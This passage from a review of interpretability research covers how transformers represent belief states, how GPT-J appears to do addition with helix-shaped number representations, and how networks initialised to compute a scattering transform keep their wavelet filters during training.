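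R² was 0.49. The transformer's readout identified the current direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for an ideal observer who knew the model and the rules. A control transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the directions, and only about 0.08 from learning the ring. The advantage over the control disappeared before the first change of direction in each document, as expected, because the ring doesn't help there. In a separate test on the average activations for each direction, the true ring fitted better than all 2,519 other orders.

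Without a planted variable, the researcher has to find both the states and the geometry. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features that might form such a geometry. A group can have the right shape even if position within it adds nothing to what the individual features predict, so Levinson tested whether position improved the predictions. Only three groups passed near their corners and four in their interiors, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

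### Addition on a helix

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for the Clock formula in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models, mainly the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-J answered 80 percent of the study's addition problems correctly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the model's representation of each number a with nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle as a increases, and adding the linear term turns the circles into a helix. To test the fit, they ran the model on a problem with a different number in place of a, substituted the fitted representation of a, and measured how much of the original answer's logit was recovered. The helix recovered more than a polynomial fit or the same number of principal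 components, and almost as much as the real activations. The circles without the linear term did nearly as well as the helix.

The helix did less well on other tasks, and principal components outperformed it on three of the five tested: integer division, a calculation with even numbers, and finding the unknown in an equation. The representation of numbers therefore probably contains something the helix leaves out. For addition, however, removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole representation.

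Kantamneni argues that the model combines the helices for a and b into one for a+b, as in the Clock algorithm. At the last token, a helix for a+b fitted nearly as well as 27 principal components. Layers 14 to 18 appear to build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 appear to turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires, and individual neurons' contributions to the logits were too complex to describe with simple trigonometric functions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the helix than for the Clock's steps. The fit was also considerably worse in Llama3.1-8B.

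GPT-J's mistakes provide a further check. A candidate that is off by 10 is a whole number of cycles from the right answer in the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the wave with period 100 separates the two. If all four waves were equally strong, the right answer would have a logit of 4. A candidate off by 10 would have a logit of 3.81, and a candidate off by 1 would have only 1.12. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent.

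Nikankin and colleagues (2024) propose a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, arguing that language models combine many simple heuristics. One neuron might respond when the result falls within a certain range and another when it has a certain last digit, and each raises the logits of the answers that fit. The two accounts overlap, because any rule about the last digit is a sum of waves that repeat every ten numbers. Such rules would also produce errors of exactly 10. The accounts should differ in how the model represents size. A range rule can switch on abruptly at a boundary, while the helix changes smoothly, so prompts on either side of a suspected boundary would be the most informative. Kantamneni also thinks models probably use several algorithms together.

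### Starting from the algorithm

Researchers can avoid searching for an algorithm by putting one into the network before training. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this for classifying images of textures in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm, the scattering transform, applies wavelets (small wave patterns of different sizes and orientations), takes the absolute value of each result, repeats the process, and averages over the image. They set a network's weights so that it computed this transform exactly, then trained it with a penalty λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖², where Θ₀ holds the starting weights and Θ the current ones.

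The study distinguishes generic interpretations of a network from specific ones. In a generic interpretation, the layers correspond to the steps of an algorithm whatever the weights are. In a specific one, the trained weights have a meaning, for example as particular wavelets. Ordinary training can destroy the specific interpretation while leaving the generic one intact.

The table gives the accuracy on DTD, a collection of texture photographs, for two amounts of training data.

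| Network | 10% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, no penalty | 11.1% | 34.1% |
| Scattering transform, unchanged | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| Trained from the transform, no penalty | 19.3% | 43.3% |
| Trained from the transform, λ = 1 | 19.1% | 40.8% |

With all the data, the strong penalty lowers performance by about 2.5 percentage points, but the network still does much better than the unchanged transform. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets. A wavelet's values must average to zero, and filters trained from random weights clearly failed this test. Filters trained from the transform came much closer, especially with a strong penalty, and they stayed near the family of wavelets they started from. The worst filters drifted further with more training data.

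In this approach, the network before training is the idealised model, so the researcher asks how far training has moved the network from a known algorithm rather than which algorithm it learned. The answer applies only to networks trained this way and doesn't show what ordinary training would have produced.

A small distance between weights also doesn't guarantee similar outputs. With λ = 1 and all the data, the accuracy differs from that of the unchanged transform by 5.4 points, so the two must classify at least about 5.4% of images differently. The researcher should still compare both networks' outputs on the same images.

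In principle, a researcher could bound how far the network's outputs differ from the algorithm's. To limit the gap between training and test performance, Zhang and colleagues use a stability condition under which no change of size τ to the weights can alter any output by more than ε, as long as the network stays within a distance R of its starting weights. A move of distance R can be divided into about R/τ such changes, so the network's outputs can differ from the algorithm's by at most about εR/τ. As in the proofs described earlier, the researcher would compare this bound with the algorithm's margin on each image, but for a network with millions of weights it would probably be far too loose to use.
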